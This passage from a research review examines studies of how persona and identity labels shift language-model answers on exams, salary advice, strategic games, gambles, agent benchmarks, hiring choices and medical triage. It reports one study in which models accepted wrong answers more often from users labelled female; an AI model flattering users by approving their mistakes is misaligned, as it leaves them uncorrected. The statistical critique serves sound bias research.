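Yin and Huang call these changes implicit bias, but their measure treats increases and decreases in score alike. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the 21 labels raised the score. The large changes all occurred in models that could hardly do the problems. A score of 165 is lower than a model would get by guessing among four or five options, which suggests that many of the responses were refusals or had no readable answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the physically disabled persona scored exactly the same as the baseline.

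The "Male" label did better than "Female" in six of the eight models, worse in one and the same in one. The gap was at most 19 questions in 1,000, and a split of six to one is not statistically significant. In the MMLU results, the female label was slightly ahead in three of four models. Any effect of a persona's sex on questions with a fixed answer is small and has no consistent direction across models.

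### Expert personas and accuracy

An expert persona should be the most likely to make a model more accurate, since expertise is relevant to the task. In *Principled Personas*, expert personas either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, but they helped in far fewer. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving in 37% of tasks when given a fairly specific expert persona, such as "expert in ancient history". Gemma-2-27B, given even narrower experts, got worse in 22% of tasks and improved in half as many.

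Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report a clearer loss in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. Their main results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and some of the losses look like formatting failures. For example, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social sciences, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

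The most precise estimate comes from *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026), which tested a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 4,488 science questions under five system prompts. The prompts were "You are a helpful assistant", a single sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", a full profile of the matching profession (typically about 2,500 words), the profile of an unrelated profession, and a general guide to scientific rigor. The matching profile changed accuracy by −0.6 percentage points compared with "You are a helpful assistant", with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to +0.2. It also scored 0.5 points below the single sentence, which implies that the sentence changed accuracy by only about a tenth of a point.

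A confidence interval is more informative than a count of significant tests because it shows how large an effect the tests could have missed. Here it rules out all but a very small average benefit on these questions. Kassis works for the company that created the profiles, which makes an unfavorable result more credible.

The same experiment shows that missing answers can easily look like a persona effect. On one test, 27.9% of the first requests with the short prompt failed for technical reasons, compared with 1.2% of those with the full profile. Counting the failures as wrong answers would have put the full profile 17.6 points ahead of the short prompt. The profile of an unrelated profession gained just as much, so the advantage did not come from expertise. Kassis avoided the problem by repeating the failed requests.

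Expert personas change how models write. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5. A general expert role left the accuracy rating at 4.05, raised the depth rating from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the clarity rating from 4.90 to 4.72.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks and roles taken from real conversations. With a role assigned, ratings of factual correctness rose in seven models, by up to 9 percentage points, and fell by almost 5 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model became worse at following explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas, by 17 to 30 points. The rise in correctness is hard to compare with the results on fixed-answer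 tests, because the ratings came from a model and may be higher for answers that sound expert.

### Grading a user's answer

In their second experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues used the label to describe the user instead of the model. The prompt began with "I am a female", "I am a male" or neither, followed by an MMLU question and the user's answer. The model had to judge whether the answer was correct, replying only "Yes" or "No". Each question appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one.

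More of the differences were significant than on the exam, and in all of the significant ones the models accepted answers more often when the user was female. This included wrong answers. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that they compared only one pair of labels, but they repeated that comparison across models and for both right and wrong answers. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to produce significant results that all went in the same direction.

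The experiment included wrong answers as well as right ones, so it shows that the models were more willing to say "Yes" to women, not better at judging their answers. This leniency doesn't help a woman who wants to learn, because it leaves more of her mistakes uncorrected.

The direction is also the opposite of what a simple competence stereotype would predict. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that training has made models more agreeable toward groups that usually face prejudice. This is plausible but untested. They could have checked it by including other groups, such as refugees, toward whom models should be similarly lenient if the explanation is right. Role simulation is a poor explanation because the prompt contained no instruction to play a role.

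### Salary advice

In the third experiment, the user stated an identity and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver, Colorado, in 2024. The job was a junior or senior position in one of five fields, including law, medicine and engineering. The model had to reply with a single dollar figure, and the researchers collected 30 replies to each prompt. Ten pairs of labels, ten jobs and four models gave 400 comparisons.

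The Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another, showed significant differences in 111 comparisons, or 28%, when chance alone would produce about 20. The share ranged from 21% for GPT-4o Mini to 34% for Mixtral. The models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men. Suggested salaries were also lower for people of color and Hispanic users. Expatriates tended to get higher figures, and refugees mostly got lower ones.

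The researchers then combined the labels with the highest and lowest average salaries into a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee". The expatriate got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 comparisons. The researchers picked these two extreme cases because of the earlier results, so we can infer little about a typical user from this result. But they collected new replies for the combined labels, and differences due only to chance would not have reappeared so consistently.

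Salary advice has no answer key, but a group's average pay is a poor basis for it, because the user asked what to request for a particular job, not what people like them usually earn. The labels may carry real information, since women earn less than men on average and a refugee may have qualifications that local employers do not recognize. But a woman who follows the lower figure may end up with lower pay for the same work.

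### Why the effect grows

Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that social and economic questions reveal bias better than knowledge tests do. The rise from 5 of 720 comparisons to 111 of 400 exaggerates the difference, because the two tests are not equally sensitive. A slight influence usually won't change whether an exam answer is right or wrong, but it can change a dollar figure, and with 30 replies to the same prompt even a small shift can be statistically significant. The repeated replies also show only how much a model varies on one exact wording. A harmless rewording might shift the figures too, but the experiment couldn't measure by how much because it had no paraphrases or arbitrary labels, such as "I am left-handed".

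Another difference is that the label described the model in the exam but the user in the other two experiments. This probably matters less than the change of task. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy on knowledge questions was only slightly higher when they gave the role to the audience instead of the model.

Labels could affect answers more on some tasks than on others because the model is less sure of its answers on those tasks. If a label multiplies the odds of a particular answer by 1.2, an answer the model already gives 99% of the time rises to 99.2%, while one it gives 50% of the time rises to 54.5%. This would also explain why labels moved the scores of weak models most in the mathematics study.

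By this reasoning, a meaningless word could also have a growing effect, so growth alone is not evidence of stereotypes. The direction of the shifts is better evidence, because the salary results broadly follow familiar inequalities, which stereotype association predicts and prompt noise does not. Role simulation is again a poor explanation, because the label described the user. Word-matching remains possible, since the training text must contain many passages in which "female" appears near a lower salary, and the experiment did not test synonyms.

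Identity labels can have little effect even when questions have no right answer. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) had models fill in psychological questionnaires as people called "Ms." or "Mr." and a surname associated with one of five ethnic groups. The personas made no significant difference on a questionnaire about seeking gains and avoiding losses. On another about beliefs concerning gender and sex, where men and women might be expected to differ, the personas made only slight differences on one of the five scales, in two of the three models. On a depression questionnaire, male and female personas differed significantly only for GPT-4o mini. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, moving both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B into a different severity category.

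A title and a surname may be a weaker signal than an explicit label. The models may also have firm default answers to questions about beliefs, perhaps because companies train them to respond to sensitive topics in a particular way. A label would then have little influence, even though these questions have no correct answer. On this account, a label's effect depends on how settled the model's answer is without it and how strongly the training text connects the group to the subject. Researchers could test this by measuring how much a model's answers vary without any label, then checking whether labels have the largest effect on the questions where answers vary most.

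## Games, gambles and agent tasks under an assigned identity

Many decisions that people might hand to a model, such as how much risk to take with savings or whether to trust a business partner, have no correct answer, just like salary advice, so a persona's effect on them is not necessarily an error. A model told to be a woman has made an error if it gets an arithmetic problem wrong, whatever the cause, but if it turns down a gamble, it may be accurately portraying a cautious person. Researchers have tested personas on both kinds of task, and on strategic games that fall somewhere in between.

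### How choices become a reasoning level

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, had 22 models play 13 games, 30 times each. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In most of the games, two players choose at the same time, and a table shows what each receives for every combination of choices. One example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both try, while either can catch a hare alone. The model receives these payoffs:

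| | Other player hunts stag | Other player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Model hunts stag | 8 | 0 |
| Model hunts hare | 7 | 5 |

The better choice depends on what the other player will do. Hunting stag has the higher average payoff only if the other player also hunts stag more than five times in six.

Jia and colleagues therefore used the choices to estimate a reasoning level, the number of steps of thinking about the other player, instead of scoring them as right or wrong. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes the other player is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. In the stag hunt, a level-1 player expects an average payoff of (8 + 0)/2 = 4 from stag and (7 + 5)/2 = 6 from hare, so hare is better. Players at higher levels expect others to lean toward hare, which increases hare's advantage over stag.

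Real players do not always choose the action with the higher expected payoff, so the method adds some randomness. Under the logit rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × payoff), where λ measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If two actions pay 3 and 2, the probability of choosing the better one is:

λ = 0.5: exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(1)) = 62%

λ = 2: exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(4)) = 88%

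At λ = 0 the player ignores the payoffs and chooses at random. Jia and colleagues set λ = γ × k for a player at level k, so players who think more steps ahead also choose more consistently. They assumed that levels follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with mean τ. They then fitted τ and γ to the 30 choices and reported τ as the model's reasoning level.

The stag hunt shows what this amounts to. If γ is large, every player above level 0 hunts hare almost every time, while level-0 players do so half the time. The share of players at level 0 is e^(−τ), so:

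share hunting hare = 1 − e^(−τ)/2

In a game like this, the reasoning level is mostly another way of writing how often the model picked one action. A model that hunts hare in 24 of 30 runs gets a level of 0.92, and 27 runs gives 1.61. Two values that recur in the published results, 0.916 and 1.322, are exactly what this formula gives for 24 and 26 runs out of 30.

### When a change of taste looks like deeper reasoning

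The method assumes that the payoffs in the table match the player's preferences, but a persona can change those preferences. Suppose a model chooses hare in 24 of 30 runs, and in 27 of 30 after the prompt tells it to be a cautious person who hates coming home with nothing. Its estimated level of reasoning rises from 0.92 to 1.61, although its reasoning about the other player may not have changed. A trusting persona that led the model to choose stag more often would make it appear to reason less deeply.

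The logit rule makes this ambiguity hard to avoid because it multiplies λ by the payoffs. A level-1 player sees a difference of 2 between hare and stag, and at λ = 0.5 hunts hare 73% of the time. If caution makes the player treat the difference as 4, the figure rises to 88%. An analyst who assumes that the difference is still 2 will conclude that λ has doubled to 1.

The models' own explanations suggest that this is a practical problem. A revised version of the paper, *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, examined the reasoning of the three strongest models and found that o1 consistently compared the worst outcome of each action. In a cooperation game, it passed up a possible payoff of 8 because the other action guaranteed at least 5. Someone who looks only at worst outcomes does not need to predict the other player, yet o1's level in the basic stag hunt was 2.80, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o.

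The persona prompt encourages such changes in preference. It lists the person's characteristics, then instructs the model to "consider the risk preferences and decision-making processes" of someone like that. But the game instructions are to maximize the number the model gets from the table. The persona therefore changes the task, as it does under Gupta and colleagues' instructions, and here it also conflicts with the stated goal.

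The estimates are also fragile for a reason unrelated to personas. A symmetric game with two actions yields a single percentage, which cannot determine both τ and γ. A smaller γ with a larger τ may fit the same choices just as well. For GPT-4o, the published γ is 0.000 in five of the 13 games. If γ is that close to zero, players at every level choose nearly at random, so all values of τ fit about equally well.

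### Gender and sexual orientation in the games

Each persona prompt described a complete person, with an age, gender, education, marital status, place of residence, sexual orientation, disability status, race, religion and political affiliation. Jia and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a model's reasoning level compared with a reference group. They reported in the abstract of the paper's first version that GPT-4o reasoned more deeply when the persona was female than when it was male, and that Google's Gemma 2 reasoned more deeply as a heterosexual person than as someone of another orientation.

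| Model | Persona | Reference group | Change in level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Female | Male | +0.274 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | Female | Male | −0.036 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 | Asexual | Heterosexual | −0.224 | 0.134 |
| Gemma 2 | Bisexual | Heterosexual | −0.099 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 2 | Homosexual | Heterosexual | −0.160 | 0.142 |

A change is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. The gender effect for GPT-4o was 0.274, which is barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.52. In the stag hunt formula, an effect of that size is roughly the difference between hunting hare in 26 runs and in 27. The effect disappeared when the prompt asked GPT-4o to reason step by step.

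None of the three Gemma results is significant. All are negative, but they share one reference group, so an unusually high estimate for the heterosexual personas would lower all three. The revised abstract no longer mentions Gemma and says that Gemini 2.0 reasons less deeply under minority sexuality personas, but the three Gemini coefficients are not significant at the 5% level either. The revised text also says that homosexual and bisexual personas raised GPT-4o's level, but its table shows negative coefficients for both.

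The number of tests is a bigger problem. The tables without chain of thought contain 22 features for each of 22 models, or 484 coefficients. If no feature had any effect, about 24 of them would be significant at the 5% level and about five at the 1% level. The actual numbers are 30 and five. Two of those five concern women, with increases of 0.190 for a small Granite model from IBM and 0.146 for Claude 3 Opus. But the female coefficient is positive in only 14 of the 22 models, which could easily happen by chance. None of the 484 coefficients would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple testing.

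The researchers also report that chain of thought increased the number of features with a significant influence, but their tables show that the number at the 5% level fell from 19 to 13 for the 13 models tested with and without it. Chance alone would produce about 14. A possible exception is GLM-4, which gained 0.616 as an atheist with chain of thought, nearly four times the standard error, although the same persona had almost no effect without it.

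Personas may still influence strategic choices despite these results. With a standard error of 0.126, the regression would usually not detect a gender effect of 0.2 in GPT-4o. But the study provides little evidence that any particular identity changes how a model plays. Even a well-established shift in the estimated level could reflect caution or trust instead of depth of reasoning.

### Gambles without a correct choice

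Researchers use gambles to measure caution. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave ten models a standard test that the economists Holt and Laury introduced in 2002. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between two lotteries. The safe lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises by ten percentage points with each row.

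In the fifth row, where that chance is 50%, the average winnings are:

safe: 0.5 × $2.00 + 0.5 × $1.60 = $1.80

risky: 0.5 × $3.85 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $1.975

The same calculation for other rows shows how the balance shifts.

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Safe lottery, average | Risky lottery, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.475 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.975 |
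| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about average winnings switches to the risky lottery at row 5. A person who still prefers the safe one there gives up 17.5 cents on average to avoid an even chance of winning only a dime, which is a matter of taste rather than a mistake. Only the last row has a correct answer, because there the risky lottery is certain to pay $3.85 and the safe one $2.00.

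The models had to reply with only the number of the row where they would first choose the risky lottery. Any permitted reply, from 1 to 10, means switching only once and taking the $3.85 in the last row, so the format rules out the only choices that a researcher could call errors.

To assign a gender, the prompt told the model that in all later answers it was "a woman. A female human" or used the corresponding words for a man. Other prompts gave it the role of a finance minister, someone living through a national disaster, or a resident of the United States or Europe. The researchers requested 35 replies for each prompt.

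Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek's reasoning model made safer choices as a woman than as a man. Grok 3 may have done the reverse. Gender did not affect the choices of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which mostly switched to the risky lottery at row 5, explaining that it was worth more on average from there on. Mazyaki and colleagues present these comparisons in charts without significance tests, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences exceed the ordinary variation between replies. A further problem is that Llama 3.1 8B gave 138 unusable replies in 450 requests.

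Two of the prompts tested whether the models could follow direct instructions about risk, by telling them to be a cautious person or a lover of risk. Most models moved in the requested direction, but DeepSeek's chat model took more risks when told to avoid them, and Llama 3.1 8B barely reacted. If a model cannot play a cautious person when told to, its answers as a woman reveal little about how it links gender and risk. The GPT-5 results are more informative, because those models appear to have followed the direct instructions but did not treat "woman" as an instruction about risk. They tended to calculate averages, which may have given them an answer that a label could not easily change. Reasoning alone does not guarantee this, because the DeepSeek model that responded to gender also reasons before it answers.

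Mazyaki and colleagues cite research in which women, on average, took fewer risks than men. A model that makes safer choices when assigned a female persona could be simulating the role faithfully. They see this as a strength because they want assistants that can represent the preferences of many different people, but Jia and colleagues treat sensitivity to a persona's gender as a possible bias. The two teams disagree about what a model should do with a persona, and more precise measurements of the shift would not settle the disagreement.

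A simulation can shift answers in the right direction and still be inaccurate. Men and women differ in risk-taking on average, but many women take more risks than many men, so a model that made every woman cautious would portray women poorly. Models can also get the overall level of risk aversion wrong. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini were generally more risk-averse than the real survey respondents they were meant to imitate. Switching the prompts between English and Chinese also changed the simulated attitudes significantly. Language can be a clue to someone's culture, but the change also suggests that answers may depend on the form of the prompt as well as its description of the person.

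Two small changes to the Holt-Laury test could separate role simulation from stereotype association. First, the prompt could assign the label to the user instead of the model, as in "I am a woman. Which row should I switch at?" A safer recommendation could then not come from role simulation. Second, the prompt could tell the model to maximize average winnings. Row 5 would then be the only correct answer, so switching later under a persona would be an error.

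### Agent tasks with checkable results

An agent is a model that acts in a series of steps, for example by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. Agent tasks usually have a definite goal, so a persona that lowers the success rate makes the model less useful, even if it is playing the role faithfully. A user who needs a working database query is worse off if the model fails to write one because it is playing someone who couldn't.

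In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B with 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. They used five benchmarks:

- ALFWorld, in which the agent carries out household chores in a simulated home described in text
- WebShop, in which it searches a simulated online store for a product that meets a customer's requirements
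- a competitive card game
- an operating system test, in which it works through typed commands
- a database test, in which it writes queries in the language SQL

The last two tests have clear standards of success. *AgentBench* (2023), which introduced them, gives the example of counting the users whose files are stored outside the usual directory.

The table shows each model's baseline score without a persona and, in parentheses, the lowest and highest scores among the six personas based on race or origin.

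| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 78.2 (59.1–70.9) | 71.2 (45.0–77.0) | 61.7 (37.9–57.9) |
| ALFWorld | 52.0 (46.0–56.0) | 86.0 (86.0–92.0) | 72.0 (70.0–76.0) |
| Operating system | 34.0 (31.9–38.2) | 31.9 (31.9–38.2) | 45.8 (43.1–49.3) |
| Database | 50.7 (48.0–51.3) | 33.7 (32.7–33.7) | 55.7 (54.3–56.7) |
| WebShop | 58.2 (57.2–58.9) | 57.0 (56.7–58.5) | 60.6 (60.2–63.6) |

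The headline result, a loss of up to 26.2%, comes from the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the prompt said the model was from Africa. That figure is in percentage points, and the relative loss is 37%. No other benchmark in the table shows a similar drop, and many personas raised the scores.

Cao and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. They used deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so running an identical prompt again would reveal little about noise. They also did not test harmless rewordings of the prompts. The number of tasks in each benchmark still gives some idea of how much the scores could vary by chance.

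According to *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), the database test has 300 tasks. The largest change on that test, from 50.7 to 48.0, is a net loss of eight tasks. By McNemar's test, this loss would not be significant if at least 18 tasks (6%) changed result, counting changes in both directions.

Cao and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini did worse on ALFWorld's household chores as a man and better as a woman, which they connect with stereotypes about housework. The scores were about 46% and 56%. ALFWorld scores always move in steps of two points, which suggests 50 tasks, so the difference is five tasks. That is not significant even if the two identities' results differed on only those five. The result fits the stereotype, but 50 tasks are too few to establish that the assigned gender had an effect. The same caution applies to the finding that DeepSeek-V3 did better at chores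 as a doctor.

The changes in the card game are too large to dismiss as easily, but their cause is unclear. The researchers assigned each persona through a short exchange before the task. The user's message said "From now on, you are" followed by the role, and could include context about it. The model's scripted reply then offered to help with any questions. The baseline had no such exchange, so it differs from the persona prompts in more than the identity.

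Much of the loss may come from the prefix itself, which is about answering questions and might disrupt play whatever identity it contains. Of the 18 combinations of model and race or origin, 17 scored below the baseline, and the average loss was between 11 and 14 points in every model. A neutral prefix, such as "From now on, you are a person", would have shown how much of the loss came from the identity.

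The prefix cannot explain why scores differed so much between personas. Stereotypes do not explain the pattern well either, because a widely shared stereotype should push different models in the same direction, and these results often go in opposite directions. The white persona had the largest loss of the six in Qwen3, at 23.8 points, but gained 5.8 points in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 also dropped to 48.5 with the Christian persona, while GPT-4o mini improved slightly. On a poster about the study, Cao and colleagues call the shifts "consistent, patterned failures" rather than random fluctuations.

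Prompt noise is a plausible alternative explanation for the swings because a card game can magnify small differences. If one word in the prompt changes an early move, the opponent faces a different position, and the rest of the game may change too. A small difference is less likely to build up this way in a single database query. The study does not report how many games each score is based on, so the swings could also come from a small sample.

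If an irrelevant preamble can lower an agent's benchmark score by 20 points, that score is a poor guide to how the agent will perform with a different system prompt. Such a drop shows that performance is fragile, but not that the assigned identity is responsible. To show that, researchers would need to run many games with each persona, use several wordings of the prompt, and compare the results with those for arbitrary personas like the ones in *Principled Personas*.

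## Gender labels on job candidates and patients

A model that screens job applications or advises patients usually has no persona. The identity labels in its prompt describe the applicants or patients, so role simulation cannot explain a shift in its answers. Employers already rely on screening software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

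### Choosing between two CVs

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Language models wrote CVs for 70 professions without names or other signs of gender. Rozado then put a man's name on one CV and a woman's name on another, and asked each model which candidate suited a job description better. Every pair appeared twice, with the names swapped:

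22 models × 70 professions × 10 job descriptions × 2 versions = 30,800 decisions

About 0.4% of the replies were unusable. The table gives the results, along with those of several variations.

| What differed between the candidates | Result |
|---|---|
| A man's or a woman's name | Models chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| The name and a line stating the gender | Models chose the woman 58.9% of the time |
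| Pronouns such as "she/her" after one of the names | Models chose the candidate with pronouns 53.0% of the time |
| "Candidate A" or "Candidate B" instead of a name | Models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time |
| First or second place in the prompt | Models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time |

All 22 models favored women, and reasoning models did so about as much as the others. The significance test treats the counts of women and men chosen as separate samples, although one count determines the other. This inflates the overall z from about 24 to 34, but either value rules out chance.

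### How the swaps separate gender from order

Suppose CV X comes before CV Y in the prompt. In one version X has the woman's name, and in the other Y has it.

| What decides the choice | First version | Second version | Women chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is the better CV | X (woman) | X (man) | 1 of 2 |
| X comes first | X (woman) | X (man) | 1 of 2 |
| The woman's name | X (woman) | Y (woman) | 2 of 2 |
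| The man's name | Y (man) | X (man) | 0 of 2 |

Only a preference for one gender can move the overall share of women chosen away from 50%. A single pair can't show whether a model chose the first candidate for having the better CV or for being first. But Rozado drew the CVs at random, so over hundreds of pairs the better one should come first about half the time. If a model consistently chooses the first candidate more often, the order must be the cause.

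The percentages also give a minimum for how often each cue determined the choice. Women led men by 56.9 − 43.1 = 13.8 percentage points, so the names must have determined the choice in at least 13.8% of pairs. By the same reasoning, the order determined at least 63.5 − 36.5 = 27% of choices. The true shares could be higher, because choices that a cue changed in opposite directions cancel out in these differences.

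In the "Candidate A" test, the effect of a label looked like a slight bias toward men. Rozado first called every man "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B", and the men won 52.3% of the time, although nothing in the prompt revealed anyone's gender. The men's lead disappeared when the two labels alternated between men and women.

### Why order is a clearer surface cue than gender

The letter "A" and first place in the prompt contain no information about a candidate. Models may have learned that lists often start with the best item, or that an A is a good grade, but neither applies to CVs in a random order. The letter effect also resembles the preference for option letters that Zheng and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests. These preferences vary by model. Of the 22 models, 12 significantly favored Candidate A and two favored Candidate B, while one model preferred whoever came second.

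A woman's name, in contrast, has a meaning that a model may connect with beliefs about women and work. The models chose women more often in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48), as stereotype association predicts. But they favored women in all 70 professions (though not significantly for carpenters), so stereotypes about who does which job cannot explain the whole preference. The pronouns are harder to classify because they add no information about qualifications but may suggest a candidate's age or politics.

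Preferring the first candidate is fairly harmless if it only breaks ties. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models forced to choose use order to express indifference. Averaging their choices over both orders made their other choices easier to predict. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that order can also override a real preference. They compared résumés of similar quality using three older models. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, the order often decided the choice. When they raised the temperature and repeated the question many times in both orders, they found some preferences that the order had hidden. In one case, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

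Yin and colleagues also found that résumé order mattered more than gender. GPT-4o mini chose women 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its favored position 92.8% of the time. All three models favored the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weak.

### Rating candidates one at a time

The preference for women almost vanished when Rozado asked the models to rate each CV on its own from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference. This is probably because a model can give two similar CVs the same rating, but has to pick one when comparing them, so even a very slight preference can determine its choice.

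Rating candidates separately does not always remove the gender gap. Gao and colleagues had 13 models judge one candidate at a time and decide whether to call them back, using 48,048 pairs of profiles that differed in the gender of the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, called back only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. Ten of the 12 newer models significantly favored women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant gap. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found slightly higher scores for women across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

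Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training reversed a bias that models had learned from their original training text. The direction of the change fits that explanation, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend.

### Promotions, loans and layoffs

In a follow-up study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models a wider range of decisions. In 12 scenarios the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and in the other 12 they lost something, as in a layoff or an eviction. Rozado put a name and a line stating the gender above each person's documents, and showed the models every pair twice, once with these labels swapped.

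In the favorable scenarios, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. Removing the gender line lowered this to 54.1%, so about a third of the preference for women depended on that line. The decision was still not blind to gender, because the names indicated it.

In the unfavorable scenarios, the models chose men 51.3% of the time. The only one with a significant difference was a relationship dispute, in which the models blamed men more often. The effect of the label therefore depends on the question as well as the person. A consistent preference for outcomes that benefit women would have led the models to pick men for layoffs and evictions about as often as they picked women for promotions, and a general tendency to name the woman would have led them to choose her in both kinds of scenario.

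Order had a similar effect: the first person received 57.2% of the favorable decisions, but order had little or no effect on the unfavorable ones. This rules out the explanation that a model simply repeats the first name in the prompt. Rozado recommends averaging several decisions with the candidates in random order, so that neither benefits from being listed first. But Yin and colleagues point out that if a model always picks the first candidate, the average is a tie and doesn't show who is better.

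### A disease that is more common in women

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested a case where models should consider gender, unlike in the CV studies. A patient described two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots. Only the patient's stated age and gender varied. Each model had to name a diagnosis and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency room in 30 replies.

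| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Possible causes include a tumor, a blood clot and idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which the pressure rises without an identifiable cause. IIH mainly affects women of childbearing age, and Wong cites ratios of five to nine women for every man. A sound reasoner should therefore consider IIH more likely in a young woman than in a young man with the same symptoms.

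An invented example shows by how much. Suppose that among men with these symptoms, there is one case of IIH for every nine cases of something else. If IIH is five times as common in women and the other causes are equally common in both sexes, the odds are:

man: 1 to 9, or 1/10 = 10%

woman: 5 to 9, or 5/14 = 36%

A model should give the woman a higher probability of IIH than the man, because the gender label is useful evidence. But her probability is still below 50%, so the label isn't enough to diagnose IIH.

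The true ratio may be higher than five women to one man. *A national Swedish case-control study* found yearly rates at ages 18 to 45 of 2.35 per 100,000 women and 0.32 per 100,000 men, or about seven to one. *Sex, metabolism and social disadvantage in idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (Lawson McLean and Moes, 2026) cites a Minnesota study with a ratio of about eleven to one. If there are nine other cases for each man with IIH, as before, those ratios would give a woman a 44% or 55% chance of having it.

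Hospital records are a more direct check, because they include the other causes too. *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema* (Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues, 2026) studied emergency patients in Berlin. Papilledema is a swelling of the optic nerve caused by raised pressure in the skull. The paper's figures imply that IIH was the cause in about 64 of 85 women with confirmed papilledema (75%) and 16 of 39 men (41%), so the odds were about 4.4 times as high for women. *Etiology of Papilledema in Patients in the Eye Clinic Setting* (Crum, Kilgore and colleagues, 2020) looked at patients with no previously known cause and found IIH in 53 of 59 women and 5 of 8 men. The odds there were about 5.3 times as high for women, although eight men are too few for a precise estimate. Both results suggest multiplying the odds by five is realistic.

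### Whether the models shifted too far

Gemini diagnosed IIH in 8 of 30 replies for the 38-year-old man and in all 30 for the woman of the same age. Multiplying odds of 8 to 22 by five gives 40 to 22, or about 19 replies in 30. The larger increase isn't necessarily excessive, because the number of replies does not directly measure the probability the model assigns to a diagnosis. A model that always names the most likely disease will switch completely to IIH once IIH becomes more likely than any alternative.

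Wong also used a temperature of 0.3, which makes the likeliest answer more dominant. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. If the diagnosis depended on a single choice between two tokens, the calculation would be:

man's odds before sharpening: (8/22)^0.3 = 0.74

woman's odds before sharpening: 5 × 0.74 = 3.7

woman's odds after sharpening: 3.7^(1/0.3) ≈ 78, or 99%

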